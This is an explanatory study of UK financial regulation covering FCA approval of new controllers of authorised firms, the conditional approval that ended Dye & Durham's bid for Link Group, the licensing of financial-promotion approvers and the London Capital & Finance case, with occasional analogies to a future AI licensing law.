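Suppose the Leeds advice company gets its permission, and five years later a larger rival offers to buy 40% of it. The FCA approved the company partly on the strength of its founders, and the rival could soon be giving them orders, so the FCA has to approve the rival too. This requirement comes from Part XII of FSMA, *Control Over Authorised Persons*, which contains section 178. The rival has two protections that the founders lacked when they applied: the FCA can refuse only on certain grounds, and the purchase counts as approved if the FCA takes too long.

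### Who counts as a controller

A person usually becomes a controller by holding 10% or more of the shares or votes in an authorised firm or its parent company. For some kinds of firm, regulations raise this first threshold to 20%. The rival's 40% would exceed either threshold. The Act sets further thresholds at 20%, 30% and 50%, so the rival would need approval again if it later reached 50%, but not if it went from 40% to 45%. An owner who sells shares and drops below a threshold has to notify the regulator but does not need its approval.

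Some holdings do not count. For example, a custodian that holds shares for their real owner can ignore them if it votes only on written instructions.

A person with a much smaller stake can still be a controller if the stake gives them "significant influence" over how the firm is managed. The FCA's guidance *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (FG24/5, 2024) lists signs of such influence, including the right to appoint a director, a veto over the business plan, and a history of recommendations that the board almost always follows. A shareholder with 3% of the Leeds company and a veto over its strategy might therefore need approval.

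The rule on acting in concert can also apply to small shareholders. In one of the FCA's examples, a shareholder with 2% of the votes promises one with 9% that it will never vote. The FCA would treat each of them as controlling 11%, so both would need approval. The rules also cover companies further up the chain of ownership, so if the rival had a parent company with a parent of its own, all three would have to notify the FCA.

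### The notice and the deadline

For its section 178 notice, the rival must carry out criminal background checks and prepare detailed ownership charts, evidence of its funding and an explanation of the risks in its plans, according to the FCA's *Submit a change in control notification*. If the rival is borrowing much of the price, the FCA may also ask for the loan agreements.

The FCA must acknowledge a complete notice by the end of the second working day after it arrives. If the notice is incomplete, the Act requires the FCA to tell the buyer "as soon as reasonably practicable", but the FCA tries to send a list of the missing items within ten working days.

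The assessment period is 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, starting on the day the FCA acknowledges a complete notice. If it had acknowledged the rival's notice on Monday 7 September 2026, it would have had until Friday 27 November to act.

The FCA can stop the clock once, by asking in writing for more information. It must do this by the 50th working day, which in the example is 13 November. The clock restarts when the information arrives, or after at most 20 working days for most buyers already under UK financial supervision and 30 for buyers that are unsupervised or based abroad. A 20-day pause would move the rival's deadline to late December, and a 30-day pause to mid-January. The FCA can ask further questions later, but the clock keeps running while it waits for the answers, so its staff have good reason to ask everything in the first request.

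If the period ends before the FCA has announced a decision or told the buyer that its notice is incomplete, the Act treats the purchase as approved ("deemed approval"). If the FCA had sent the rival nothing by the evening of 27 November, the rival could have completed its purchase the following Monday without conditions.

The FCA can usually prevent this. It decides whether a notice is complete, and under FG24/5 it can reverse that decision later if new information emerges or the buyer alters the deal. It can also object because information is incomplete, so an overstretched case officer could object and leave the buyer to start again, although the buyer could challenge the objection in the Upper Tribunal.

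The FCA made 1,221 decisions about controllers in the year to March 2026, and only one was late. The FCA's *Regulating existing businesses 2025/26* attributes the delay to an operational error, and that buyer presumably got its approval by default. The FCA was late in deciding on about 2% of new firms in the same year.

Buyers also got their answers fairly quickly. The FCA reports that between January and March 2026 the median wait was 41 calendar days, and three-quarters of buyers waited no more than 65. These waits are counted from the day a notice arrived, whether or not it was complete. The deadline of 60 working days is at least 84 calendar days, so most buyers would have had a decision in time even if the clock had started on arrival. The FCA therefore cannot have been meeting its deadline mainly by calling notices incomplete. It kept this up while its workload grew from 251 cases in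 the first quarter of the year to 365 in the last.

The threat of deemed approval may explain some of this punctuality. The FCA (2026) rates itself green on this deadline only if every case is on time, while 95% is enough for most other types of application. Under a similar rule, changes to certain investment funds take effect automatically after a month, and the FCA dealt with all of those on time too. But a new owner is often easier to assess than a new firm, because the firm already has a record and some notices concern only a reorganisation within a group of companies, for which the FCA asks for less information. The figures do not show how much of the difference comes from the rule rather than the easier work.

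Part XII has a separate procedure for a failing bank, because its rescue may not be able to wait twelve weeks. The Bank of England can transfer the bank's shares to a buyer before the regulator has finished its assessment. The buyer then owns the shares, but the Bank of England casts the votes attached to them until the regulator decides. If the regulator objects, the Bank of England can order the buyer to sell. Deemed approval does not apply. An urgent sale can therefore go ahead without giving an unapproved buyer control of the failing bank.

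### The grounds for refusing a buyer

The regulator must consider whether the buyer is suitable and whether the purchase is financially sound. It may object only if the information it receives is incomplete or if it has reasonable grounds under one of the six headings in section 186.

- **The buyer's reputation.** The FCA looks at honesty and at competence, including the buyer's experience of running financial firms.
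- **The people who will direct the firm.** They need the right reputation, knowledge, skills and experience.
- **The buyer's finances.** The FCA usually looks three years ahead. It accepts that buyers borrow, but asks whether the debt could weaken the buyer or the firm.
- **The firm's own soundness.** The firm must still be able to meet its financial requirements and the threshold conditions under its new owner.
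- **The structure of the new group.** Regulators must be able to supervise the firm effectively and exchange information about it.
- **Financial crime.** The regulator can object if it reasonably suspects money laundering or terrorist financing in connection with the purchase, or an increased risk of either.

The FCA could not refuse the rival on the grounds that the price was too high or that it disliked large advice companies. Section 185 also requires the regulator to "disregard the economic needs of the market", so a shortage of independent advisers in Leeds would not justify an objection.

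A closed list like this protects buyers from arbitrary refusals, and it works because regulators have seen most of the ways a bad owner can damage a financial firm. Parliament would find it harder to write one for AI models, because it would have to list the grounds for refusing a model before anyone knew what it could do.

### Approval, objection and what follows

The regulator can approve the purchase outright, propose to approve it with conditions, or propose to object. To object or impose conditions, it must give the buyer a warning notice before the assessment period ends, but its final decision can come later. Any conditions in the warning notice apply immediately, as interim conditions. A buyer who keeps to them can complete the purchase while arguing that the regulator should drop them.

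*FCA announces rejection of change of control application*, by the law firm RPC, explains that buyers usually withdraw quietly once they know the FCA is against them, much as new firms do, so they seldom receive a formal objection. It describes an exception from 2015, when the FCA objected to a woman who wanted to buy 33% of Ubiety Wealth Management. She had told the FCA that she resigned from an earlier job, but the FCA concluded that her employer had suspended and then dismissed her. The FCA objected because she had not been candid, and it never published the allegations that had led to her dismissal.

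An approval lasts for one year unless the regulator sets a different period, and deemed approval lasts just as long. A buyer who completes the purchase after the approval has expired commits an offence.

It is also an offence to buy without giving notice, to complete the purchase before the regulator has decided or the assessment period has ended, to break a condition, or to give the regulator information that is false in an important respect. Each of these is punishable by a fine. A court can imprison a buyer for up to two years for going ahead despite an objection or for disobeying a Bank of England order to sell.

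The regulator can also object to an existing controller that bought without giving notice, broke a condition, or has since given the regulator grounds to object under section 186. For example, the FCA might approve the rival this year and object to it three years later after discovering that its directors had committed fraud.

After issuing a warning notice to a controller, the regulator can also issue a restriction notice, which can take effect the same day. This can stop the controller from voting, selling the shares, acquiring more or receiving dividends. If the regulator's objection becomes final and the controller still holds the shares, a court can order their sale. The controller gets the proceeds, less the costs. The Leeds company could carry on advising its clients throughout, because these orders apply to the shares, not the business.

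### When the regulator can attach conditions

Under section 187 of FSMA, as in force in May 2026, a regulator may attach conditions to its approval of a buyer in three situations.

In the first case, the regulator may impose conditions if it "would propose to object to the acquisition" without them. The second is much wider. It covers any conditions the regulator considers "desirable", provided their purpose is "to advance any of that regulator's objectives". In the third, the other regulator has directed it to impose the conditions. For example, the PRA can in some cases direct the FCA to approve a buyer only on certain terms.

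Section 61 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* added the second situation from 29 August 2023. Until then, unless the other regulator intervened, the FCA could impose conditions only on a buyer it would otherwise have refused. The Treasury's *Explanatory Notes* to the 2023 Act trace this limit to an EU directive, and explain that regulators sometimes had serious concerns about a buyer but not enough evidence to object.

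Suppose the authorities in another country are investigating the rival's chief executive for fraud. The FCA does not know whether the allegations are true, and they may be too weak to justify an objection. The old rule would have required the FCA to approve the purchase unconditionally, but under the new one it could require the chief executive to stay off the Leeds company's board until the investigation ends.

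The failure of Greensill Capital, a finance company, added to the pressure for change. Osborne Clarke's *New power for UK regulators over change of control* (2023) quotes the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which wanted to stop anyone "who would not be granted a banking licence in their own right" from owning an existing bank.

The FCA's objectives include protecting consumers, protecting the integrity of the financial system and promoting competition, so it can justify many conditions as advancing one of them. Section 187 rules out only one type of condition, a requirement to buy a stake of a particular size. The FCA can also vary or cancel a condition later, so it could tighten or relax the terms as it learned more about the buyer.

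FG24/5 adds very little to the statute. Its chapter on conditions is two short paragraphs. The FCA writes that it may impose conditions where this advances any of its objectives, and gives one example, a buyer subject to unfinished proceedings. Elsewhere it suggests that a buyer under investigation might consider whether this is the right time for a purchase. The guidance does not describe typical conditions or explain how the FCA would decide whether a condition was too harsh. A buyer reading it before signing a contract would have little idea what the FCA might ask for.

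Osborne Clarke noted that regulators had used conditions sparingly, and thought the new power might lead to more of them. The FCA's quarterly figures combine conditional and unconditional approvals, so they do not show whether this has happened. The best-known condition dates from a year before the new power, when the FCA still had to show that it would otherwise have objected.

### The bid for Link Group

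Link Group was an Australian company with several businesses in Britain. One of them, Link Fund Solutions, was responsible for running the Woodford Equity Income Fund, which opened in 2014 and was named after the investor Neil Woodford. Its duties included making sure that the fund could raise enough cash to repay investors who wanted to leave. On 3 June 2019, Link Fund Solutions suspended withdrawals because it doubted that the fund could raise enough. The FCA began investigating the company two weeks later. In October, the company decided to close the fund permanently, and many investors faced heavy losses.

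The investigation was still under way in 2022, when the Canadian software company Dye & Durham tried to buy all of Link Group for £2.1bn (Scottish Financial News, *FCA imposes £306m condition on £2.1bn takeover of Link Group*). The group included seven FCA-authorised firms, and Dye & Durham needed approval to control each of them.

According to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2022), the last of the buyers' notices reached the FCA on the evening of 13 June. On Friday 9 September, almost 13 weeks later, the FCA issued a warning notice proposing to approve the purchase of Link Fund Solutions with conditions. The buyers objected on Sunday and again on Monday 12 September, and the FCA confirmed the conditions that same Monday. It approved the purchase of the other six firms without conditions.

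The FCA thought Link Fund Solutions had probably mismanaged the fund and might have to pay investors up to £306 million, which could be more than the company had, even with its insurance. If the company paid out everything it owned, it would no longer meet the threshold condition on appropriate resources, which gave the FCA grounds to object under section 186. The buyers offered to leave the company's existing money in place but would not commit to adding any before the purchase was complete.

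The FCA told the buyers to sign a legally binding deed before they completed the purchase. They would have to promise that, if the FCA ordered Link Fund Solutions to compensate investors and the company could not pay in full, they would arrange the rest of the money within three months. The company could first contest the order before the FCA and in the Upper Tribunal. If the FCA cleared the company, the buyers would pay nothing. The total compensation could not exceed £306 million. If the FCA ordered that amount and Link Fund Solutions could find £200 million, for example, the buyers would have to provide the other £106 million.

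Some press coverage made the condition sound harsher than it was. Fakhir (2022), in *FCA Condition Puts Link, Dye & Durham Deal In Peril*, reported that the FCA had told the buyer to set aside at least £306 million. The decision notice did not require the buyer to set aside any money, and £306 million was the maximum possible compensation.

The FCA had to decide about the buyers within its assessment period, before it had made any finding against Link Fund Solutions. If it had simply approved the purchase, the company's new owner would have had no duty to help compensate investors. If it had objected, the company would have stayed with Link Group, which had not promised to help either. The condition let the FCA decide on time, leave the question of blame until later, and still try to make sure there would be enough money to compensate investors.

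It also went further than protecting the soundness of one company. In a statement later that month, the FCA said it wanted "the right funding" in place so that investors could receive as much compensation as possible. The takeover let the FCA ask for that money, because the buyers needed its consent.

### A condition that worked as a refusal

Dye & Durham did not make the promise. In a press release on 12 September, Dye & Durham (2022) said it was assessing the effect of the condition, and warned that the FCA's approval was one of the terms of its contract with Link Group. If it could not accept the condition, the contract could not go ahead in its existing form. Link Group's shares fell 20% on the news, and Dye & Durham revised its bid.

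On 20 September, the FCA sent Link Fund Solutions a draft warning notice at the end of its investigation. The draft proposed a £50 million penalty as well as the compensation, which Dye & Durham put at £306,096,527. It also triggered a separate clause in the takeover contract about the Woodford fund.

The deal ended on 23 September, eleven days after the FCA's decision. Dew (2022), in *Link/Dye & Durham deal fails to proceed*, notes that the deal had strong shareholder support and the approval of the Australian competition authority.

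The FCA's condition was probably not the only reason the deal collapsed. In *Link Group takeover deal collapses on FCA Woodford conditions*, Baxter-Derrington lists three contract terms that the parties had not met and were unlikely to meet: the FCA's approval, the clause about the Woodford fund, and approval from Luxembourg's financial regulator. Dye & Durham might have walked away because of the draft warning notice even if the FCA had approved the purchase unconditionally. But both British obstacles concerned the same possible compensation bill, and the buyer was plainly unwilling to take on that risk at the price it had offered.

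The FCA had officially approved the takeover, but the result was much the same as if it had objected. One difference is that the buyer knew from the condition what it would have to do to go ahead. Dye & Durham could have made the promise and offered Link Group's shareholders less, or tried to persuade Link Group to share the cost. After an outright objection, a buyer usually has less to negotiate with.

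Under the 2022 rules, the FCA could impose a condition only if it had grounds to object to the purchase, and its decision notice set out those grounds. The buyer therefore could not complain that the FCA had used a condition to get around the limits on its power to refuse. Since August 2023, the FCA has been able to impose conditions even when it has no grounds to refuse the buyer. It could block a purchase for a reason not listed in section 186 by setting a condition that no buyer could afford.

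The buyer could refer such a condition to the Upper Tribunal, but a takeover may fall through before an appeal can help. Dye & Durham had 28 days to go to the Tribunal, and its deal collapsed in less than half that time.

A law on AI releases could have the same weakness. A regulator could approve a model's release on the condition that the developer first prove nobody would ever misuse it. The developer could never use that permission, but the regulator could report that it had refused nothing. The law would protect developers better if it required the regulator to explain why it expected each condition to be achievable, and allowed a quick appeal on that point.

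### What the investors received

The FCA's condition applied only to Dye & Durham, but it also affected the value of Link Fund Solutions to other potential buyers. Taylor Wessing's *FCA intervenes on change in control* (2022) predicted that any later buyer would probably face the same demand. In October 2022, Link Group announced that it would explore ways to sell its fund business. While the compensation claim remained open, it would have struggled to find a buyer for Link Fund Solutions as a company.

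In 2023 the financial services group Waystone bought the business without becoming the owner of Link Fund Solutions, the company that might owe investors £306 million. CCPC's *Determination of Merger Notification M/23/021* (2023), the Irish competition authority's ruling on the deal, lists several Link companies that Waystone was buying outright, but only "certain business assets" of Link Fund Solutions. A buyer who takes over a firm's business without buying its shares does not become its controller, and usually does not take on most of its old debts.

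Any approval rule that applies to the purchase of a company is limited because the parties can sometimes sell the valuable part of the business instead of the shares. The condition that the regulator would have imposed on a share sale then never applies. The asset sale did not necessarily harm the Woodford investors, since whatever Waystone paid Link Fund Solutions could go towards their compensation. The equivalent under an AI law would be a developer selling a model's weights to another company while the regulator's conditions stayed with the seller.

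Link Fund Solutions eventually settled, agreeing to hand over all its available assets, and its parent company voluntarily added £60 million, according to Slaughter and May's *Global Investigations Bulletin* (2024). Together these contributions created a £230 million fund for investors. In April 2024, almost five years after the suspension, the FCA issued its final notice, which found that the company had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence and had not treated its customers fairly.

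According to the law firm CMS, the final calculation of what the company owed was £298.4 million. The FCA accepted the lower sum available under the settlement, so investors as a group received about 77p for every pound of compensation that the FCA thought they were due. The FCA also gave up the £50 million penalty it would otherwise have proposed.

The parent's £60 million was the part of the settlement most like the promise the FCA had wanted from Dye & Durham, since it came from an owner with no legal duty to pay. The failed takeover may have helped bring about this payment, because Link Group had learned that it would struggle to sell Link Fund Solutions until it dealt with the claim. But Link Group also had other reasons to settle, such as ending a long public dispute with the regulator, and nobody can tell how much it would have paid without Dye & Durham's bid.

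The settlement also gives a rough idea of what the promise would have cost. Link Fund Solutions provided about £170 million, excluding its parent's contribution. If it had paid the same amount under Dye & Durham's ownership, and the FCA had ordered the full £298.4 million, Dye & Durham would have owed about £128 million. This is under half of the £306 million in the headlines, but more than twice what Link Group paid. Investors would have received everything the FCA thought they were owed, provided that the order was upheld on any appeal and Dye & Durham could pay.

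## Licensing the firms that approve financial advertising

The FCA examines every new firm and every new controller itself, but it does not read every advertisement for an investment. Section 21 of FSMA leaves most of that work to private firms. For example, a brewery that wants to sell bonds to the public normally has to find an authorised firm to approve its advertisement first. Since February 2024, the approving firm has usually needed the FCA's permission to approve advertisements for others.

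### What section 21 forbids

The ban in *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 21* (2000) also applies to a business that gets someone else to communicate an invitation to invest, so the brewery could not avoid it by paying an influencer to praise the bonds. Lawyers call such an invitation a financial promotion, and it can be a website or a poster in a shop window.

An advertiser does not need approval if one of the many exemptions the Treasury has created by order applies, such as the one for promotions aimed only at investment professionals. A business that breaks the ban commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, according to the FCA's *PERG 8.2 Introduction*. It may also be unable to hold investors to their agreements.

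The FCA can often control the sale only through the advertisement. In *Introducing a gateway for firms who approve financial promotions* (2022), the FCA explains that a company issuing bonds its buyers cannot resell is generally not carrying on a regulated activity. The FCA therefore cannot usually impose requirements on the brewery, but it can impose them on the firm that approves the brewery's advertisement.

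The approver must make sure the promotion is clear, fair and not misleading. For the brewery's bonds, that includes asking whether the business could pay 8% after fees and commissions. The approver does not need to be certain that it could. Approval is not a recommendation to buy, though one respondent to the FCA's consultation worried that investors would treat it as one.

### Why the Treasury found the old rule too loose

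Until February 2024, any authorised firm could approve a promotion for almost any product, so a firm that arranged car loans could have approved the brewery's bonds. The theory was that a firm that met the threshold conditions and followed the FCA's rules was fit for the task.

HM Treasury's *Regulatory Framework for Approval of Financial Promotions* (2021) reports that some approvers did not understand the products being advertised, while others understood them but did not investigate. The FCA had found that some firms approved promotions without properly assessing whether the company could deliver the advertised returns, and that some took the advertiser's information at face value. The FCA also had no complete list of approvers, so it often learned that a firm was approving promotions only after consumers had been harmed.

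By September 2023, the FCA had nine enforcement investigations open into the approval of promotions. Two of the best-known failures, at the bond seller London Capital & Finance and at the approver used by the crypto exchange Binance, happened before the new rule took full effect.

The Treasury considered making approval a regulated activity, like advising on investments. It decided against this because approving someone else's promotion would then have been a regulated activity, but a firm publishing its own would not. It preferred to ban all authorised firms from approving promotions for others and let each one apply to the FCA for permission.

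The Treasury also decided against requiring FCA consent for each promotion, which would have been a heavy burden on firms. Some respondents wanted automatic permission for firms in industries where approving promotions was already a core part of the business. The Treasury refused because the FCA had never specifically assessed those firms for this work.

### The new ban and its exemptions

Parliament put the ban into section 55NA of FSMA in 2023. Under *Permission to carry on regulated activities*, an authorised firm that approves a promotion without the necessary permission is treated as having broken an FCA requirement. The firm could face a fine or public censure, but the breach is not in itself a crime.

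The advertiser has more to lose. The Treasury explained that a business would commit an offence if it used a promotion approved in breach of the ban. The brewery therefore has a strong reason to check the FCA's public register, which shows whether a firm can approve promotions for others.

A firm does not need approver permission for its own promotions, even if an unauthorised business communicates them. It also does not need permission to approve promotions for companies in its group or for its appointed representatives, which are businesses that carry on regulated activities under the firm's responsibility. In all these cases the approver should know the product well, but it has a direct interest in the sale.

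### Applying for permission

An authorised firm can apply at any time, and a new firm can apply while seeking authorisation. The fee was £5,000 when the scheme began.

Applicants must name the types of investment they want to cover. The FCA's *Permission to approve financial promotions* discourages them from asking for blanket permission. The FCA ordinarily expects to grant permission only for the types in which an applicant can show competence and expertise, and it looks at the regulated activities the firm already carries on. According to the FCA's *Applying to approve financial promotions for unauthorised persons*, the FCA would not usually expect a firm that deals only in consumer credit to apply for permission to approve promotions for shares or bonds.

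A firm that wanted to approve advertisements for the brewery's bonds would have to explain how it checks that an offer is genuine and commercially viable, how it tests an advertised return, and how it would withdraw an approval. It would also describe the experience of the staff who do this work and estimate how many promotions it would approve, what it would charge, and how much of its revenue would come from approvals. The FCA may interview key staff for the riskiest applications.

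An existing firm must also list the promotions it approved for unauthorised businesses in the previous 12 months. This list gives the FCA better evidence than it has about most new firms. The FCA can refuse the application if the listed approvals may have caused harm.

The FCA can refuse permission, or grant a narrower one, if it considers this desirable to advance one or more of its operational objectives. This test is much wider than the closed list of grounds for refusing the buyer of a firm. Several respondents complained that the FCA's explanation of when it might refuse was too broad. The FCA replied that it would generally narrow a permission if the applicant lacked the expertise or systems for some of the promotions it wanted to approve.

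The legal deadlines and the procedure for refusals are the same as for a new firm, and a late decision does not count as approval.

The FCA limits permissions by type of investment, which is imprecise because two bonds of the same type can carry very different risks. It tells approvers to turn down any promotion they are not equipped to judge, even if their permission covers it. A permission is also unlikely to mention the categories the FCA considers too risky for unrestricted marketing. Approvers must instead give the FCA reasonable notice before they start approving promotions in those categories.

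### Duties after permission

The approver of an investment promotion must keep checking it for as long as the advertiser uses it, and withdraw approval if it no longer complies. In its *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025), the FCA praised one firm for installing software that detects changes to its clients' websites. Without a similar check, an approver might not notice if the brewery raised the advertised return after its page was approved.

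The FCA originally wanted approvers to report every approval within seven days. Its final policy paper, *Introducing a gateway for firms who approve financial promotions* (2023), explains that it narrowed this requirement because of respondents' feedback. One respondent approved about 60 items a week, and five doubted that the FCA could review reports as fast as they arrived. The FCA now requires these reports, with a copy of the promotion, only for cryptoassets and for products that firms may not mass-market to ordinary investors, such as speculative mini-bonds.

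An approver must also report within seven days if it withdraws or changes an approval because of concern about possible harm to consumers or dishonesty by the advertiser. This applies to every type of product. The FCA can ask for more reports from firms it is concerned about.

Every six months, each approver reports how many promotions it approved, by type of product, and how many complaints it knows of. It also reports its revenue from approvals and its total revenue. The FCA uses these returns to spot firms that are approving unusual products or products outside their permission. The complaints figure is probably too low, because an unhappy investor would normally complain to the company behind the promotion, and the approver learns of the complaint only if that company passes it on.

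The FCA can vary or cancel a firm's permission when it considers this desirable to advance its objectives. It can also do so if the firm has gone 12 months without giving or refusing any approvals. Because refusals count, a strict firm does not risk its permission by turning advertisements down. A firm can challenge a variation or cancellation in the Upper Tribunal.

### The change-over

Existing approvers could apply between 6 November 2023 and 6 February 2024. The ban took full effect the next day. Approvers that had applied in time could continue approving promotions until the FCA decided their cases, but the others had to stop.

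This avoided a sudden shortage of approvers, but it let weak existing approvers benefit from slow decisions. They could keep working while the FCA decided, whereas a new firm usually loses business while it waits.

If the FCA refused a firm permission to approve promotions, the firm's existing approvals remained valid, and it still had to monitor those promotions. The firm could withdraw its approval of a promotion that broke the rules, but it could not approve a corrected version. The FCA was therefore relying on a firm to monitor old promotions just after judging it unfit to approve new ones.

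### The results

The FCA gave the results in a reply to a freedom of information request in autumn 2025. Of the 107 firms that applied in the first window, 75 had received permission, 30 had withdrawn their applications, one had been rejected, and one was still waiting for a decision. Another 27 firms had applied since then, and 17 of them had received permission. The FCA did not say how many of the other ten were still under assessment. It had not cancelled any firm's permission.

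The firm still waiting for a decision had applied at least 19 months earlier, longer than the law allows for deciding even an incomplete application. Presumably, it could still approve promotions under the transitional rules.

When the FCA designed the scheme in 2022, it knew of 39 active firms that had approved promotions for others. It later forecast between 47 and 100 applicants and received 107. Some applicants may have been planning to start approving promotions, but the FCA had probably known about only a minority of the market, and the scheme has at least given it a list of firms.

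The 30 withdrawals are as hard to interpret as those by new firms. Some applicants may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal, but others may have found that an exemption covered them or that the work was not worth the trouble. The figures also don't show how many successful firms got a narrower permission than they wanted, which would be the best measure of how seriously the FCA applies its competence test.

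The FCA can restrict a firm without cancelling its permission, so the absence of cancellations does not mean that it took no action against approvers. In 2024, 18 authorised firms agreed to restrictions on communicating or approving promotions, and the FCA imposed restrictions on two more. It did not say how many of the 20 were approvers for other businesses.

### What private approval makes possible

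The FCA licenses firms to approve financial promotions, and each firm checks every promotion it approves and answers to the FCA for it. A law on AI could use licensed private auditors in a similar way.

The advantage of licensing approvers is scale. The firm that approved about 60 items a week would approve some 3,000 a year, more than twice the number of new firms the FCA decides on. Firms could not handle such volumes if each decision took months, although the volume does not show how carefully they check. Under the new scheme, the FCA had received only 134 applications from approvers in almost two years.

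Approvers can also control businesses that the FCA does not authorise. In 2024, the FCA suspected that one approver's client was promoting investments illegally. After the FCA raised this, the approver began requiring prospective clients to block British visitors from their websites, social media pages and apps before it would go any further with them. The FCA changed the behaviour of many firms by dealing with only one.

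This only works if the advertiser seeks approval. Google, Meta and most other large platforms have helped by accepting only financial promotions that a regulated firm has made or approved. But the FCA said in early 2025 that X and Discord would remove unlawful promotions only in exceptional circumstances. The FCA issued 2,240 public warnings about unauthorised firms and individuals during 2024.

### Who pays the approver

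The approver's income usually comes from the businesses it checks. The brewery wants quick approval, and an approver that often refuses may lose customers to one that doesn't. The brewery can also try a second approver after the first has refused. The FCA expects an approver to consider telling it about a refusal if the product itself looks illegitimate, but approvers have no general duty to report refusals.

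The FCA asks about approval income in the application and every six months to learn how far each firm depends on it. Losing a client would hurt a small firm that earns 80% of its revenue from approvals, perhaps mostly from two clients, far more than a bank that earns 1% from them. Reporting this dependence does not reduce it, and the rules do not limit the share of revenue that may come from approvals or from one client.

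Licensing fewer approvers could make other problems worse. Respondents told the Treasury in 2020 that a shortage of approvers would raise prices, and that some businesses might have to seek approval from a competitor. The competitor would have a reason to refuse a good promotion.

The best evidence on how well approvers check promotions comes from the FCA's *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards*, published in May 2026. The FCA looked at ten approvers working for buy-now-pay-later, crowdfunding and corporate finance businesses. The strongest made sure every promotion was accurate and clear and reached the right audience. Others approved claims without evidence, or let ordinary investors see promotions meant for professionals. Some relied on third-party templates instead of doing their own checks. One firm had to carry out remediation, and some websites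 had to block ordinary investors.

These faults closely resemble those the Treasury described in 2021, so licensing has not removed them. It is unclear whether licensing has made them rarer, because the FCA did not say how many of the ten firms fell short and had no comparable survey from before the change. Its sample may also have included promotions from before February 2024. The findings also do not prove that fees caused the poor checking, since a firm might copy a template because it lacks time or skill.

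The figures for promotions changed or withdrawn after the FCA intervened are also of limited use. Authorised firms changed or withdrew 19,766 promotions in 2024, almost double the 2023 total. But this includes firms' own advertising, and one firm accounted for 6,792 of the promotions, many of them old ones it withdrew as a precaution, according to FIN.'s *FCA 2024 fin proms data shows increased action against misleading adverts*. The FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4* is a little more specific, listing approvers for crypto firms among the sources of the most common breaches that quarter.

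The FCA could not estimate the benefits in advance either. It expected the reporting duties to cost between £0.45 million and £4.68 million over ten years. On its figures, they would pay for themselves if they saved 1.1 million investors an average of between 41p and £4.25 each, a small sum for people who might otherwise lose thousands of pounds.

### What the approver risks

Fear of punishment could outweigh the approver's wish to please a client, but the approver has little to fear from investors. If the brewery fails, investors cannot claim from the UK's financial compensation scheme merely because an authorised firm approved the advertisement. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, can consider a complaint about the approval only if the approval was connected to a regulated activity.

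The FCA chose not to extend the Ombudsman's powers, partly because it wanted enough firms to stay in the market. Most respondents agreed, but the Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, objected strongly. It argued that investors should be able to seek redress from a firm responsible for some or all of their losses.

The FCA can use its own powers to get compensation for investors if a bad approval caused significant harm. An approver's incentive to be careful therefore depends heavily on whether the FCA finds out about bad approvals and decides to act. For most products, the FCA does not receive a copy of the promotion, so it relies on half-yearly totals, complaints and occasional reviews.

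## Two firms that went wrong after approval

A permission stays conditional only if the regulator can change its terms later and notices when they need changing. The FCA could have restricted London Capital & Finance, a company selling bonds to the public, more than two years before it did. It acted sooner against the crypto exchange Binance, but its order applied to a British company that had no customers.

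### Changing a permission after granting it

Under section 55L of FSMA, the FCA can impose a requirement on an authorised firm at any time, whether or not the firm agrees. The Act calls this the own-initiative requirement power, and *Permission to carry on regulated activities* sets out three grounds for using it. The firm may be failing, or likely to fail, a threshold condition. It may have gone at least 12 months without carrying on a regulated activity that its permission covers. Or the FCA may consider a requirement desirable to advance one of its operational objectives, such as protecting consumers. This last ground does not require the FCA to show that the firm has broken any rule.

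The FCA could forbid the Leeds company to take on new clients or dispose of its assets. The FCA Handbook's *Limitations and requirements that the FCA may impose* (2025) gives both as examples. Under a related power in section 55J, the FCA can also narrow the permission itself.

A change of this kind normally takes effect only when the firm can no longer challenge it, which could be many months later if the firm goes to the Upper Tribunal. The FCA can make the change immediate, or set a date for it, only if it reasonably considers this necessary. Either way, it must give the firm written reasons, and the firm can argue its case to the FCA, the Tribunal or both. If the change is immediate, the firm must comply in the meantime. An AI regulator would need a similar power to suspend public access to a model on the day somebody found a way around its safeguards.

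Firms can also ask the FCA to impose a requirement on them. These requirements are voluntary in law, but a firm that asks for one often knows that the FCA will otherwise act on its own initiative.

After a takeover, if the FCA is uncertain how the new owner will affect the firm, it can impose a requirement even when none of the usual three grounds applies.

### Reviews by outside experts

A regulator may suspect a problem without knowing enough to choose the right restriction. Section 166 of FSMA lets the FCA obtain a report on a firm from an independent expert, called a "skilled person" in the Act. The FCA sets the scope of the review, the firm pays for it, and either can appoint the expert.

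The firm under review therefore pays the expert, much as an advertiser pays an approver. But the firm cannot narrow the review to avoid awkward questions, and the FCA can choose the expert itself if it does not trust the firm to do so.

The FCA uses these reviews sparingly. It commissioned 28 in the year to March 2026, across all the firms it regulates. According to Wiles, it commissioned seven between April and June 2025 and six between July and September, and four of those six were about financial crime. Another 11 followed in the last three months of 2025 (FCA's *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q3*) and four in the first three months of 2026 (FCA's *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q4*).

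### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold the public mini-bonds, which buyers usually cannot resell, and said it lent the proceeds to businesses. The bonds ran for up to five years and paid up to 8% a year. By December 2018, 11,625 people had invested more than £237 million. LCF went into administration on 30 January 2019, and a year later its administrators estimated that investors might get back as little as 25% from its assets.

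At the Treasury's direction, the FCA appointed Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, to investigate how it had regulated LCF. *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (Gloster, 2020) concluded that the FCA had not supervised LCF in a way that let the regulator fulfil its legal objectives.

LCF's permission had very little to do with its bonds. The company held an old consumer credit licence, and when the FCA took over the regulation of about 50,000 consumer credit firms in April 2014, LCF had to apply for authorisation along with the others. In June 2016 the FCA gave LCF permission for credit broking, which means introducing borrowers to lenders, as a sideline. A year later the FCA widened the permission to include corporate finance work, such as advising companies on investments.

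LCF did not use these permissions. Its business plan put its revenue from regulated business in 2015 and 2016 at £0, and later filings were similar. By the summer of 2017, the FCA could probably have restricted LCF simply because the firm had gone 12 months without doing the work it was authorised to do.

Gloster found that LCF needed no permission to issue the bonds because this was not a regulated activity, although LCF may have given regulated investment advice in a few cases. The gateway had therefore never tested the business that investors were putting their money into.

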